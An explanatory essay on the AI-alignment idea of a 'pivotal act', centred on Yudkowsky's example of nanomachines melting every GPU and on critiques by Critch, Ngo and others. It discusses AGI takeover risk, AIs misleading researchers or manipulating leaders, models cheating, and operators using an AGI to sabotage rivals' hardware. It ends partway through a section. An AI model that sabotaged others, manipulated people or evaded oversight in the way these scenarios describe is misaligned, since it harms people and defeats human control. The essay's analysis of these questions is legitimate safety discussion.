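# Why alignment writers illustrated pivotal acts with deliberately extreme examples

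## What is a pivotal act, and which examples were given?

A pivotal act is a single action that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's prospects, typically by preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. The term belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend without catastrophic side effects. People who use it usually assume that the act would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can and, in these debates, usually much more.

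The best-known example of a pivotal act is using self-replicating nanomachines to find and melt every GPU (graphics processing unit) on Earth. Most large AI systems train and run on these chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example from 2021 onward but said he did not advocate it. Other alignment writers have since argued over why he picked something so extreme and what harm the choice did.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the vocabulary in this debate arose. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's first decade to 2000–2009. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described itself as a research nonprofit in Berkeley working to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* later ranked policy and communications above research, and MIRI (2025)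 called for international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence. A conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, brought the GPU example into print. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI, wrote the main criticism of pivotal acts in 2022. Nearly all of the debate took place in chat logs, forum posts and comments, many on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded.

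### The worry behind the idea

If one group builds an AGI and is careful not to run it at a dangerous level of power, its lead will not last, because chips are widely available, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and a rival can steal the code. In his chat with Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that in the best case only a very few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years.

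Yudkowsky had described the sequence more fully in another online chat that month, with mostly anonymous participants. He imagined DeepMind arriving first. Unless somebody stole the code at once, a second group would follow in about a year, and if that group were Anthropic, it might also hold back. Two years after that, Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists at home and intelligence agencies copying from one another would catch up, and he did not see how the world would survive after that. One careless builder is enough to cause disaster, so restraint by the early ones only delays it. When a participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, Yudkowsky answered that the problem was technical, because at any level of cooperation he thought remotely plausible, the leaders could not make a sufficiently powerful system safe before the others caught up.

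*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, repeated the argument with slightly different numbers, with five others becoming able to destroy the world two years after the leader. Yudkowsky wrote that building something harmless doesn't solve the problem, because a sponge is harmless but doesn't stop Facebook from ending the world six months later.

None of these intervals comes with a calculation, and they vary from text to text. The argument requires only that the gap be shorter than the time it takes to solve alignment, and that the leader have no gentler way to protect everyone else. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) objected to pivotal acts but accepted most of this argument. He agreed that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually and cause human extinction, though he wanted the blame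 to fall on "the world" for allowing it, not on the first group. A commenter under the essay was less sure, and asked whether the leading project could leave its rivals alone and use its own safe AI to deploy vaccines, deter attackers and broker agreements. The commenter later conceded that less cautious projects might outpace one that spent time and money on safety, but still doubted that extinction was very likely.

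*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that if the wide spread of AGI means death, the obvious use for one's own AGI is to keep other AGIs from destroying the world.

### A guarded term

The phrase is older than the GPU example. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, had an entry on it from 2015, according to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022). The post's author began to hear the term in discussion only in 2020 and saw it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. He or she suspected that most people had picked it up from context without reading the entry.

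Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which is a deliberately very high bar. Arbital labels the term "guarded", meaning that the definition comes with a warning against stretching it. Otherwise, someone whose project turns out to matter less than they had hoped might keep arguing that it could still be relevant through some strained chain of events.

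Arbital's page gives the example of an AI locked down so tightly that it can only prove mathematical theorems chosen in advance, with a machine checking each proof and then discarding it. This does not count as pivotal under Arbital's definition, even if it would advance mathematics and so help alignment research, because it would be only one of many helpful contributions and would leave the danger from other AI projects unchanged. Another example is a researcher who takes a grant for "AI safety" and writes about driverless cars putting truckers out of work, on the theory that unemployment slows growth, slow growth sours relations between countries, and sour relations make an arms race harder to prevent. The definition exists largely to block arguments of this kind.

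A card game on the same page shows the threshold for a pivotal act most clearly. Someone deals from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, until an ace turns up or some other card stops the dealing. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and one that slows the dealing by 1% does not count as significant on this scale.

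Until late 2021, "pivotal" described both good and bad events, so an AI wiping out humanity counted as a pivotal event. Alignment researchers kept finding that they had no crisp way to talk about the good events alone, and their usage shifted. The page was updated to match on 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, in the same month that MIRI began to release the conversations. Since then, "pivotal act" has referred only to the good kind, "existential catastrophe" to the bad kind, and "astronomically significant event" to either.

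The meaning also narrowed in a second way, which the Arbital page does not mention. Its definition covers anything that transforms the odds of a good outcome, while *AGI Ruin* uses the term only for an act that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". Most of the later dispute is about acts of this narrower kind, because readers found the idea of stopping other people threatening.

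### The examples on Arbital

The Arbital page sorts imagined events by whether they would count as pivotal acts. The last column below adds a judgement about whether each event involves acting against other people building AI.

| Event | Arbital's classification | Acts against other AI builders? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones | Potential pivotal act | No |
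| Uploading human minds to computers and running them at speeds closer to an AI's | Potential pivotal act | No |
| Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences | Potential pivotal act | Yes, by unstated means |
| Nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the above | Potential pivotal act | Depends on the route |
| A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline | Yes, by surveillance |
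| Gene therapy, widely used, that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline | No |
| Curing cancer, or making a billion dollars on the stock market | Not significant on this scale | No |

Uploading is the most detailed example. A restricted AI builds a device that scans human brains, and its operators use it to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would have about 27 years to think for every day that passed outside. This would not save anyone by itself, because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. It counts as a pivotal act because it would give them almost unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise be working at the same speed as everyone else in an arms race.

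Neither the uploads nor the enhanced humans require anyone to interfere with a competitor's machines. Only the third row is openly coercive, and even what Arbital calls its "nice case" involves an acceptable level of collateral damage. The GPU example is best understood as one version of that row. Yudkowsky could therefore have chosen a milder example from a page on his own subject. The milder examples were not necessarily easier to carry out safely. In the conversation with Ngo, he ranked engineering nanosystems as a less dangerous task for an AI than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail.

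### Melting all the GPUs

The example supposes that somebody has an AGI that can design molecular-scale machines and does what its operators want. The machines copy themselves, spread through the open air, find and melt all GPUs, and do nothing else. Without those chips, nobody, including the careless builder, can train or run a large AI system in the usual way.

Such machines remain hypothetical, but Yudkowsky meant them literally, at least as something a superintelligence could build. When someone asked him in the other September chat whether nanosystems were just a stand-in for some superpower, he pointed to *Nanosystems*, the 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, and said he treated its calculations as a known lower bound on what is possible.

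The earliest dated written use of the GPU-melting example appears to be Yudkowsky's message of 11:09 on 5 September 2021, in the conversation with Ngo that MIRI published that November. Ngo had asked what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky described the period of three months to two years and the need for some feat that would "flip the gameboard", then gave the example of building self-replicating nanosystems and using them only to melt all GPUs. He introduced the example as something he "usually" did, so he must already have been using it in conversation or in private.

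Earlier texts made the same argument without a concrete example. In December 2017, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to a stable period in which humanity could think things over, and from there to the end of the "acute risk period", during which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI argued that ending that period would take a "risk-mitigating technology", which an AGI with minimal capabilities would help to develop. It said that several plausible technologies might work but named none. By September 2021, a memorable example had replaced the unnamed technology.

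The example of destroying GPUs spread quickly. Critch's essay of April 2022 already mentioned "nanotechnology targeting GPUs", and he reported meeting people at events who said that some laboratory should "just melt all the chip fabs" (the factories that make chips) as soon as it had AGI. In June 2022, *AGI Ruin* brought the example to a much wider readership as "burn all GPUs". Yudkowsky used it in the sixth item of the list, and again in later items as shorthand for any act of the necessary size.

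Melting the GPUs, taken literally, may not meet Arbital's definition of a pivotal act. A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* pointed out that it would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones. Another commenter, under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, argued more generally that a six-year delay is pivotal for somebody whose second plan needs six years, and that the acts Yudkowsky had proposed would let humanity delay for as long as it had to. To do that, the nanomachines would have to keep preventing the production of new GPUs, which the slogan doesn't mention.

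Yudkowsky gave several reasons for using the example. It showed roughly how much power any sufficient act would need. It was about as far outside the Overton window (the range of politically acceptable proposals) as the acts he took seriously, but he could tell anyone it shocked that he didn't plan to do it. He also used it to test alignment proposals by asking whether the resulting system could shut down all the world's GPUs. In a comment under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he said he had worded the example as he did "to be frank about these things being scary".

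Critch argued that a laboratory intending to carry out a pivotal act would frighten its rivals into racing, and that half-joking talk about such acts could badly alarm outsiders and damage the institutions that tolerated it. He wanted many institutions to reach the same safe outcome in many steps, through a "pivotal process". Other critics thought the idea pushed people towards single heroic acts, which rarely make a complex system safe. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, one easier to align and just as far outside the Overton window, but he did not name it.

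## What did the GPU example show about the power required?

Yudkowsky used the GPU example mainly to convey scale. In items 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* he argued that nobody can save the world with an AI too weak to be dangerous, and melting the GPUs stood in for whatever the leading group would have to do instead. The items are full of asides, but the argument rests on three premises:

1. A weak, safe system does not stop the next builder, which was the point of Yudkowsky's remark about the sponge.
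2. Stopping every other builder takes great power. The others don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as the leader, so the leader needs an AI that can do things no human could work out how to do.
3. Nothing that powerful is passively safe, meaning safe because the system is too weak to do serious harm, whatever its goals are.

Together these points imply that there is no "pivotal weak act", Yudkowsky's term for an act that would prevent the catastrophe but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. The leader would therefore have to align a system that could kill everyone if the alignment failed.

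Yudkowsky defends the claim about passive safety by arguing that skills carry over from one task to another. A system that can design machines to hunt for chips can also design machines to hunt for people, much as anything good at driving red cars will be good at driving blue ones. He compares an AGI doing pivotal work to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown. Developers can let a system fail millions of times in training, but they couldn't let it fail a thousand times at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. The good behaviour it learned in safe conditions would therefore have to hold the first time it was dangerous.

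Most of the dispute is about whether stopping everyone takes so much power. Item 7 sets three conditions for a pivotal weak act. The AI must be passively safe, the act must prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people must be unable to do it already without the AI. The last condition excludes anything governments or companies could do today, so a pivotal weak act would have to be something that people can't do unaided but that an AI could do before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists.

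### A test for alignment proposals

In item 6, Yudkowsky uses the example to ask anyone with an alignment method how that method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He writes that many clever-sounding proposals then fail in one of two ways. Either the resulting system can't do anything so powerful, or it can and the method no longer makes it easy to align. He doesn't require perfect alignment, since he says elsewhere in the list that he would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

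In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought it might, because a fairly shallow system with a huge memory and a deep search might prove something just beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. He thought this would offer a plausible way to save the world if aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other people from building AGI, so an AI that could only prove theorems would not be powerful enough for a pivotal act.

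Ngo also proposed a planner that only works out what to do in hypothetical situations and leaves humans to read the plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical, which would make it as dangerous as an AI built to act. A strong enough planner therefore has the power required but isn't easy enough to align. To show that the danger doesn't depend on the form of the output, he gave the example of a one-line computer command that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which produces a high-level plan with perfect safety. He argued that the danger of a planner comes from the amount of thinking needed to find a plan that works.

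The test is good at exposing methods that are safe only because they are weak. It is less useful for judging a method meant to solve one part of the problem, or to help many people each reduce the risk a little. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to looking for single decisive acts at all. Ngo told Yudkowsky that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", then agreed to work within it for the sake of the discussion. Yudkowsky replied that many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world, and he called this a major crux. The test cannot settle that crux, because anyone who applies it already assumes that something as large as shutting down the GPUs is necessary.

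### What kind of bound is it?

Yudkowsky called the example of melting every GPU "a mild overestimate" of the power required to save the world, so it should not be read as a lower bound. Calling it an overestimate also let him deny that he wanted anyone to do it. *AGI Ruin* does speak of lower bounds on nanotechnology, but those concern the least that such machines could physically achieve, not the least that would save the world.

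A little notation makes the difference clear. Let P(a) be the power of the weakest AI that could carry out act a, and let S be the set of all acts that would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. The minimal pivotal act is the least demanding member of S, and its power is

m = the smallest P(a) for any a in S.

If melting the GPUs is a pivotal act, then the power it requires is an upper bound on the minimum power needed for a pivotal act. If there are no pivotal weak acts, then every pivotal act requires more power than an AI can have while still being passively safe. Examples can't prove this, however many there are, because someone might have overlooked an easier act.

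The three acts below are invented, as are their power scores and the assumption that an AI stops being passively safe at a score of 40.

| Imaginary act | Invented power score | Would it prevent the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Melt every GPU | 80 | Yes, by assumption |
| A quieter act with the same result | 70 | Yes, by assumption |
| Give regulators and safety researchers very good AI assistants | 20 | Unknown |

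Someone who knows only about the GPUs can conclude that a score of 80 is enough, but the true minimum might be 79 or 5. Learning of the quieter act lowers the ceiling to 70, which means that melting the GPUs overestimates the requirement by at least 10. If the assistants also turn out to be enough, the ceiling falls to 20, well inside the safe range, and a pivotal weak act exists. Melting the GPUs still works and still needs a score of 80, so nobody could have used that score to determine whether the assistants would work.

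Even if the assistants fail, 70 is the minimum only among these three acts. To show that the overall minimum is above 40, someone would have to show that every possible act scoring 40 or less fails.

"A mild overestimate" combines two claims. The example overestimates the power required if any easier act would also be enough. The overestimate is mild if no much easier act would be enough, and Yudkowsky relies on item 7 for that claim. Naming the more easily aligned act he had in mind could have lowered the upper limit on the power required, but it would have had no bearing on the third row of the table.

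The scores also depend on the unstated assumption that all kinds of ability fit on one scale. An AI might be far better than people at designing chips but worse at persuasion. In that case, an act could require a lot of a fairly harmless skill and very little of the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky uses the example of the red and blue cars to explain why he doubts that the first AGIs will be so uneven.

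### Power and ease of alignment

Yudkowsky thought the example required about the right level of power but made alignment needlessly hard. In his conversation with Ngo, he said it would take "way too many aligned details". The machines would have to travel through the open air all over the world, tell GPUs apart from everything that resembles them, and leave people and vital infrastructure unharmed. In each of these tasks, the system could do something its operators didn't intend. One commenter asked whether the rule would be to destroy anything that performs more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, "except humans, of course". A human brain may well exceed that limit. The commenter also asked why writing such a rule safely would be much easier than solving alignment outright.

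Another act could require as much engineering skill but far fewer such details. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* who defended pivotal acts described getting an AGI to think about physics inside a small volume of space, output a few complicated machines there, and neither think about nor steer the rest of the world. If those machines were extremely fast computers for running human minds, they might matter as much as the GPU-melters. The AGI's operators would have less to specify and could inspect the machines before releasing them.

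This affects how to use the test in item 6. A method might be unable to handle swarms in the open air but still be good enough for a contained task that requires equal power. Failing the literal version of the test would then be weak evidence against the method. A fair test would be whether the method could align a system of that power on the most manageable act available. Yudkowsky never said which act he had in mind, so nobody else could apply the test in that form.

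### Would melting the GPUs be enough?

The ceiling depends on the GPU example actually being sufficient, and commenters found several ways in which it might not be.

The simplest objection, already raised under Critch's essay, was that people would make new GPUs. A commenter under *AGI Ruin* also thought the act too weak, because the public would treat it as terrorism and the police would arrest whoever was responsible, leaving nobody to stop the rebuilding. Efforts to make AI safe might then become taboo.

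Others pointed out that AI does not strictly need GPUs. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can do the same calculations more slowly, and one commenter noted that they could already run models that had been among the best less than ten years earlier. A sceptic replied that GPUs were about 20 times better for this work, and that the computation needed to reach a given result had been halving every 16 months. At that rate, closing the gap would take a little over four halvings, or nearly six years. The sceptic argued that the real figure would be more like decades, since much of the past progress came from researchers using GPUs to try things out. On these estimates, losing all GPUs would delay AI for a long time, which might or might not be long enough for somebody to solve alignment.

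Chip designers could also study which features the nanomachines detected and build an AI chip that passed as an ordinary processor. Developers might spread a training run over thousands of small computers, as volunteer computing projects do for scientific calculations. According to one reply, the operators might need further moves to keep their advantage, but anyone capable of the initial act would be capable of those too.

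In one comment, Yudkowsky described a stronger version, in which nanomachines melt all the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock" rather than cause a brief and costly delay. Another version set the limit at clusters of four GPUs and explicitly included the reactions of governments and of everyone who would try to shut the operators down or hide new clusters from them, so the act would fail if soldiers seized the AGI a week later.

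When asked whether a government would have to back the project, Yudkowsky said he could not see how anyone would realistically get that far, even if they had solved alignment. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner doubted that a small state could keep the AI from the major powers. Yudkowsky also said that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things almost as easily, or credibly threaten to. An AI that could melt every GPU would therefore give its operators something close to military supremacy.

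If the objections are right, melting the GPUs once isn't sufficient, so the power it takes sets no ceiling on the minimum needed. Only the lasting version can set one, and it takes more power. On the invented scale, an act scoring perhaps 95 replaces the one that scored 80. The objections don't show that saving the world is harder than Yudkowsky said, because the minimum could still be anywhere below the higher ceiling. They do make "mild" harder to defend, since the more power the lasting version takes, the more room there is for something easier.

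The commenter who had called the act too weak ended up close to this view. If melting the GPUs included holding off every army, the commenter suspected that the same AI could run a permanent security service against dangerous AI, which would amount to winning. The defender of pivotal acts disagreed, thinking the first aligned systems would barely manage a small set of tasks. The defender argued that building a rocket, moving the team and its AGI to the Moon and melting the GPUs from there would still be far easier than making an AI that could safely do anything asked of it. The commenter partly conceded the point about difficulty but maintained that "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of what they were now discussing.

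### The case that no weak act exists

Yudkowsky wrote at the end of item 7, "There are no pivotal weak acts." He gives three reasons: people have looked for such an act and found none; rivals are about as clever as the leader, so an act that beats them must be beyond human ability; and any AI with superhuman abilities will, by default, have some that are dangerous.

The failed search is modest evidence, because only a small community had looked, and much of the search consisted of conversations where somebody proposed an act and Yudkowsky explained why it wouldn't work. The argument from rivals is better, because it gives a reason why an AI would have to contribute something people lack. But people may lack time or numbers as well as insight. Ten thousand tireless workers who each think at the level of a good engineer can do things that no existing team can, without any of them having an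 idea that a human couldn't follow. The argument from rivals doesn't show whether such a workforce would be passively safe.

Minutes after Yudkowsky first described melting the GPUs, Ngo made his main counter-proposal, which was that the pivotal act could be to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". An AI that did this wouldn't need to interfere with anyone's hardware. Yudkowsky answered that this would require extreme levels of alignment in extremely dangerous conditions. He said anyone who could manage it should first carry out some other pivotal act that required less.

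Ngo did not see why research should be so dangerous, since it involves solving intellectual problems rather than acting on the world. He expected AIs to become much better than humans at understanding things while remaining much less inclined to pursue their own goals over long periods. Evolution had trained humans to survive and compete, and nobody would be training a research AI for that. He cited GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, which could reason a good deal but had very little agency. He predicted that AIs would become strongly superhuman at alignment research before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power.

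Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its builders call the task. He considered research more dangerous than proving theorems because a machine can check a proof, but humans have to judge a scientific result, and a clever system could mislead them. To form scientific hypotheses, the AI must also model the real world, and to design experiments, it must plan how to bring about particular consequences. He conceded that an AI would be meaningfully less dangerous if it only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, but he could think of no pivotal act that used only that skill.

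Later in the conversation he raised a circularity problem. The only way he could imagine changing the situation with an AI barely smarter than a human was to have it build a fully aligned AI. But to trust it with that, its makers would need to have aligned it already. This problem is serious if one system does all the work and nobody can check it, but less serious if people can check much of the work, or if the research breaks down into pieces that are each easier to verify than to produce.

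Ngo mentioned two other acts. AI could monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to run a joint one without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders slow things down. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring was either politically impossible or, in any form governments would accept, too leaky to work once the know-how spread. He added that the AI would do little of the work, and asked why governments couldn't try it now. He said that producing a sufficiently compelling argument amounts to superhuman manipulation, "just about the worst domain to try to align". Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would find both acts too weak, and he didn't want to spend the session on geopolitics. They stopped discussing the two acts there, although the disagreement bears directly on how much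 power is needed.

### Reassessments in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, using AI for alignment research was a mainstream plan, and its advocates had lowered the amount of power they asked for. In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that AI labour will speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that safety work must benefit comparably. He thought disaster likely if it can't, if the problem is fairly hard, and if nobody restrains development. He placed some hope in a "sweet spot", a stage of development when AIs are strong enough to help a great deal with safety but not yet strong enough to overpower humanity. This is roughly the stage that Yudkowsky believes does not exist.

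A month later, in a talk at Anthropic published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith set the concrete target of safely automating alignment research at the level of top human experts, which would not require superintelligence. He called this an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" of start-ups, borrowing the term from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. He chose this target because the research may need a lot of labour quickly, and human experts are slow and few. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he then examined how the project could fail.

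This differs from Ngo's version, which relied on AIs that were strongly superhuman at research. It is closer to Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which shows that people sympathetic to Yudkowsky's argument had already accepted that enough human-level thinking could be decisive. The difficulty with uploads was that making them would take a powerful AI. With automated researchers, the difficulty is whether they stay safe at that level and whether their work solves the problem in time.

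*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, posted by the LessWrong user lc about four years after the original, is the most direct reassessment. lc, who is not an alignment researcher, agreed with most of the list but thought the term "pivotal act" leads readers to overestimate how much power an AI needs. Helping to pause AI or align the next generation of AIs takes different skills from melting every GPU. lc also rejected the comparison with red and blue cars, at least for current systems, because AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular tasks, and their models improved much faster at those tasks than at others. Some of these tasks directly help with alignment, such as detecting when another model has cheated or checking whether a model has described its own actions accurately. lc concluded that there was now more scope for "safe" pivotal acts, since people remain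 involved and the models do work similar to what they were trained on.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that nobody can push a model far ahead in one area without making it better at everything. Models are easiest to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which favours software engineering and AI research over the conceptual side of alignment. Another commenter doubted that the recent training had improved other skills as much as Habryka implied. But the commenter also doubted that companies were training models for the kind of alignment research Habryka had in mind, or that it was easy to train for. Someone else cited automated safety projects whose published results seemed stronger than anything comparable in capabilities research. Another person objected that those projects were not central examples of what aligning a superintelligence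 requires.

lc's evidence does show that AIs can do useful safety work that people would struggle to do at the same speed and scale. A pivotal weak act needs more than that, because the work would have to prevent the last careless builder from destroying the world. lc doesn't claim to have shown this, and admits that the companies may put their effort into self-improving AI instead. On the evidence in the post and its comments, the assistants in the third row of the table still belong under "unknown", with a somewhat better chance than they had in 2021.

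The decisive step may also need no AI. In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that no decisive act humans could do themselves "apparently exists". In 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an international ban on large training runs, under which governments would track every GPU sold and be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a ban would use law and conventional force to do much of what the nanomachines were supposed to do. He had not necessarily become more hopeful that governments would agree to it. *AGI Ruin* had already allowed that a severe worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit. lc went further and argued that existing governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious, because training a frontier model had become expensive and depended on many people. A commenter replied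 that a treaty would help greatly, but that someone in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually build AGI anyway.

A successful ban would not count as a pivotal weak act under the conditions in item 7, because people could carry it out without waiting for AI. So even if Yudkowsky is right that there are no pivotal weak acts, humanity could survive without aligning anything as powerful as a GPU-melter.

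## Why name a frightening act and then disown it?

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for choosing a shocking example, at different times and to different people. One was that he wanted an act he could truthfully say he did not intend to carry out. The other was that he wanted to admit openly that any act big enough to save the world would be frightening. These reasons are in tension, because the denial should calm a worried listener and the admission should worry them more.

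Calling either of them his main reason would be a mistake. In a preface to his published conversation with Ngo, dated 6 November 2021, Yudkowsky asked readers not to write that something was his "main idea". He regarded such phrases as guesses, often wrong, about what he was thinking, and preferred people to report what he had replied.

### Three denials

Just before he brought up the GPUs on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that no sufficiently powerful act was inside the Overton window of politics, or possibly even of effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety. He considered this a social problem, separate from the technical one, and said he usually dodged it through his choice of example. If anyone said "How dare you?!", he could answer, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." Ngo had shown no indignation and five minutes later proposed alignment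 research as a pivotal act, so Yudkowsky had evidently prepared the answer for other people.

Yudkowsky repeated the point in a later comment, replying to someone who doubted that a team could melt the world's GPUs without a government behind it. He agreed that the act was unrealistic and said that this was why he talked about it. If "any children get indignant" about doing something other than letting the world end, he could give them "child-reassuring reasons" why nobody would ever do this particular thing. The reason he gave was that sending nanomachines through the open air all over the Earth is a much larger alignment problem than the easiest pivotal act he could see.

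*AGI Ruin* contains the most careful version of this disclaimer. Yudkowsky wrote that all known pivotal acts were outside the Overton window and that he expected them to stay there. He would now tell anyone who objected that he didn't advocate burning all GPUs, and that the example was a mild overestimate of what it would take to stop somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years.

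In 2021 he said only that he didn't plan to do it, which a person could also say about an act he wanted others to carry out. In 2022 he said that he didn't advocate it. The earlier answer also omits what a worried listener would most want to know, that he had another act in mind and thought it just as far outside the Overton window. He told Ngo this but left it out of the reply he had prepared for indignant people. In *AGI Ruin* he does tell the objector that something of nearly the same size is necessary, which makes that answer more honest and less comforting.

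In all three places he rejects the act because it would be too hard to align. He doesn't say that destroying other people's property or attacking equipment in other countries would be wrong, although someone who asks "How dare you?" probably has something like that in mind. His remark about children also assumes that the objectors accept his forecast and would rather let the world end than do something drastic. Some of them may not believe the world is about to end, and to them he is describing an enormous act of sabotage with nothing to justify it.

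### What the denial depends on

Yudkowsky admitted a limit to his denial in a parenthesis in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that if burning all the GPUs were not an overestimate of what was needed, it would be the minimal pivotal act and "hence correct answer", and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it. The denial therefore depends on something easier being enough, and expresses no objection in principle to destroying GPUs.

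The closer an example is to the minimum power required, the better it works as a guide to that minimum, but the less disowning it rules out. Suppose again that melting the GPUs scores 80 on the invented scale of power. If the easiest sufficient act scores 79, the example is an excellent guide, but a worried listener learns almost nothing from the denial, because the speaker still thinks somebody must do something nearly as powerful. If the easiest sufficient act scores 20, the denial rules out much more, but the example has badly misled people about how much power they would need. Yudkowsky called the overestimate "mild", which puts his estimate of the minimum much nearer to 79 than to 20.

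The listener, though, worries about how disturbing the act is more than how much power it takes. If the speaker's preferred act needed an immensely capable AI but disturbed hardly anybody, hearing him reject a more violent act of the same power would be a real comfort. Arbital's example of uploading researchers comes fairly close to such an act. But in 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that the example he had disowned seemed about right both in the power it required and in its distance from the Overton window. By his own account, then, the act he preferred was about as politically unacceptable as the one he disowned, which rules out this kind of comfort.

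He had a better reason for the denial than the parenthesis suggests. In 2021 he said he had something "more alignable" in mind, so his objection then was about ease of alignment, not power. That objection would let him truthfully reject melting the GPUs even if his estimate of the power required were perfect. It wouldn't make the denial any more reassuring, because somebody is more likely to carry out an act that is easier to align.

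Arguing from an act that nobody defends also makes criticism less useful. Yudkowsky chose the example of melting the GPUs so that he wouldn't have to defend it. A critic who finds a flaw in it has not found a flaw in the act Yudkowsky preferred, and Yudkowsky can concede the point without giving anything up. At the end of the first day's discussion, Ngo said that he himself ought to think more about pivotal acts he would "be willing to specifically defend".

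### Did the denial reassure anyone?

One LessWrong reader quoted the 2021 denial and was baffled by it. The reader wrote that burning all the GPUs would be an act of war. If people are offended because someone seems to be advocating it, the reader asked, how does it help to tell them that he is only advocating something similarly extreme, which he says is also outside the Overton window? The reader then asked, "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?"

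Another reader replied, "It reassures me." They thought Yudkowsky had done the right thing, because the indirection made it clearer that he was having a theoretical discussion and not trying to win support for that specific intervention.

This reply has some merit. It is hard to organise a campaign for an act that its best-known proponent calls unworkable, and a listener who hears him say so knows that he isn't recruiting for it. But the objector had asked about concerned people, and someone who follows these discussions and finds the indirection sensible is not a typical one. The reply also explains only why Yudkowsky wasn't advocating the melting of GPUs. It doesn't answer the objector's complaint, which was right, that he seemed to be advocating something equally bad.

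Part of the reply's reasoning came from the title of a LessWrong post, *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*. Under decoupling norms, a speaker can reasonably ask people to consider a claim apart from anything it might imply, whereas under contextualizing norms, people expect the speaker to take responsibility for the implications too. The post argues that policy discussions follow contextualizing norms, so listeners often hear a value judgement as an endorsement of some uncooperative action, and anyone used to decoupling should take care to allow for that.

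If the post is right, its argument counts against the denial at least as much as for it. Yudkowsky was asking his listeners to decouple, that is, to consider the scale of the act without assuming he wanted anyone to do it. People who listen for implications will infer that he has another act in mind that he won't name.

Critch provides better evidence than either reader's impression. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published the same month as *AGI Ruin*, he quoted Yudkowsky's remark that burning all GPUs would stop Facebook's researchers from destroying the world. Critch wasn't quite sure whether Yudkowsky meant that AGI developers should plan to burn other people's GPUs, but he thought readers could certainly take it that way, and he argued against the plan on that assumption. The remark is in item 7 of the list, and the denial is in item 6. Critch knew the field well, agreed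 with much of item 7, and had read it closely enough to quote it at length. If the denial didn't settle the question for him, it was unlikely to help a stranger who had only heard the slogan secondhand.

### The "AI immune system"

The frankness explanation came out of an argument about a different example in the same essay. Critch wanted to show that humanity could reach a safe outcome without one group imposing it, so he described an "AI immune system". In this system, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become "way more secure", and a network of non-nuclear emitters of electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics, would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents.

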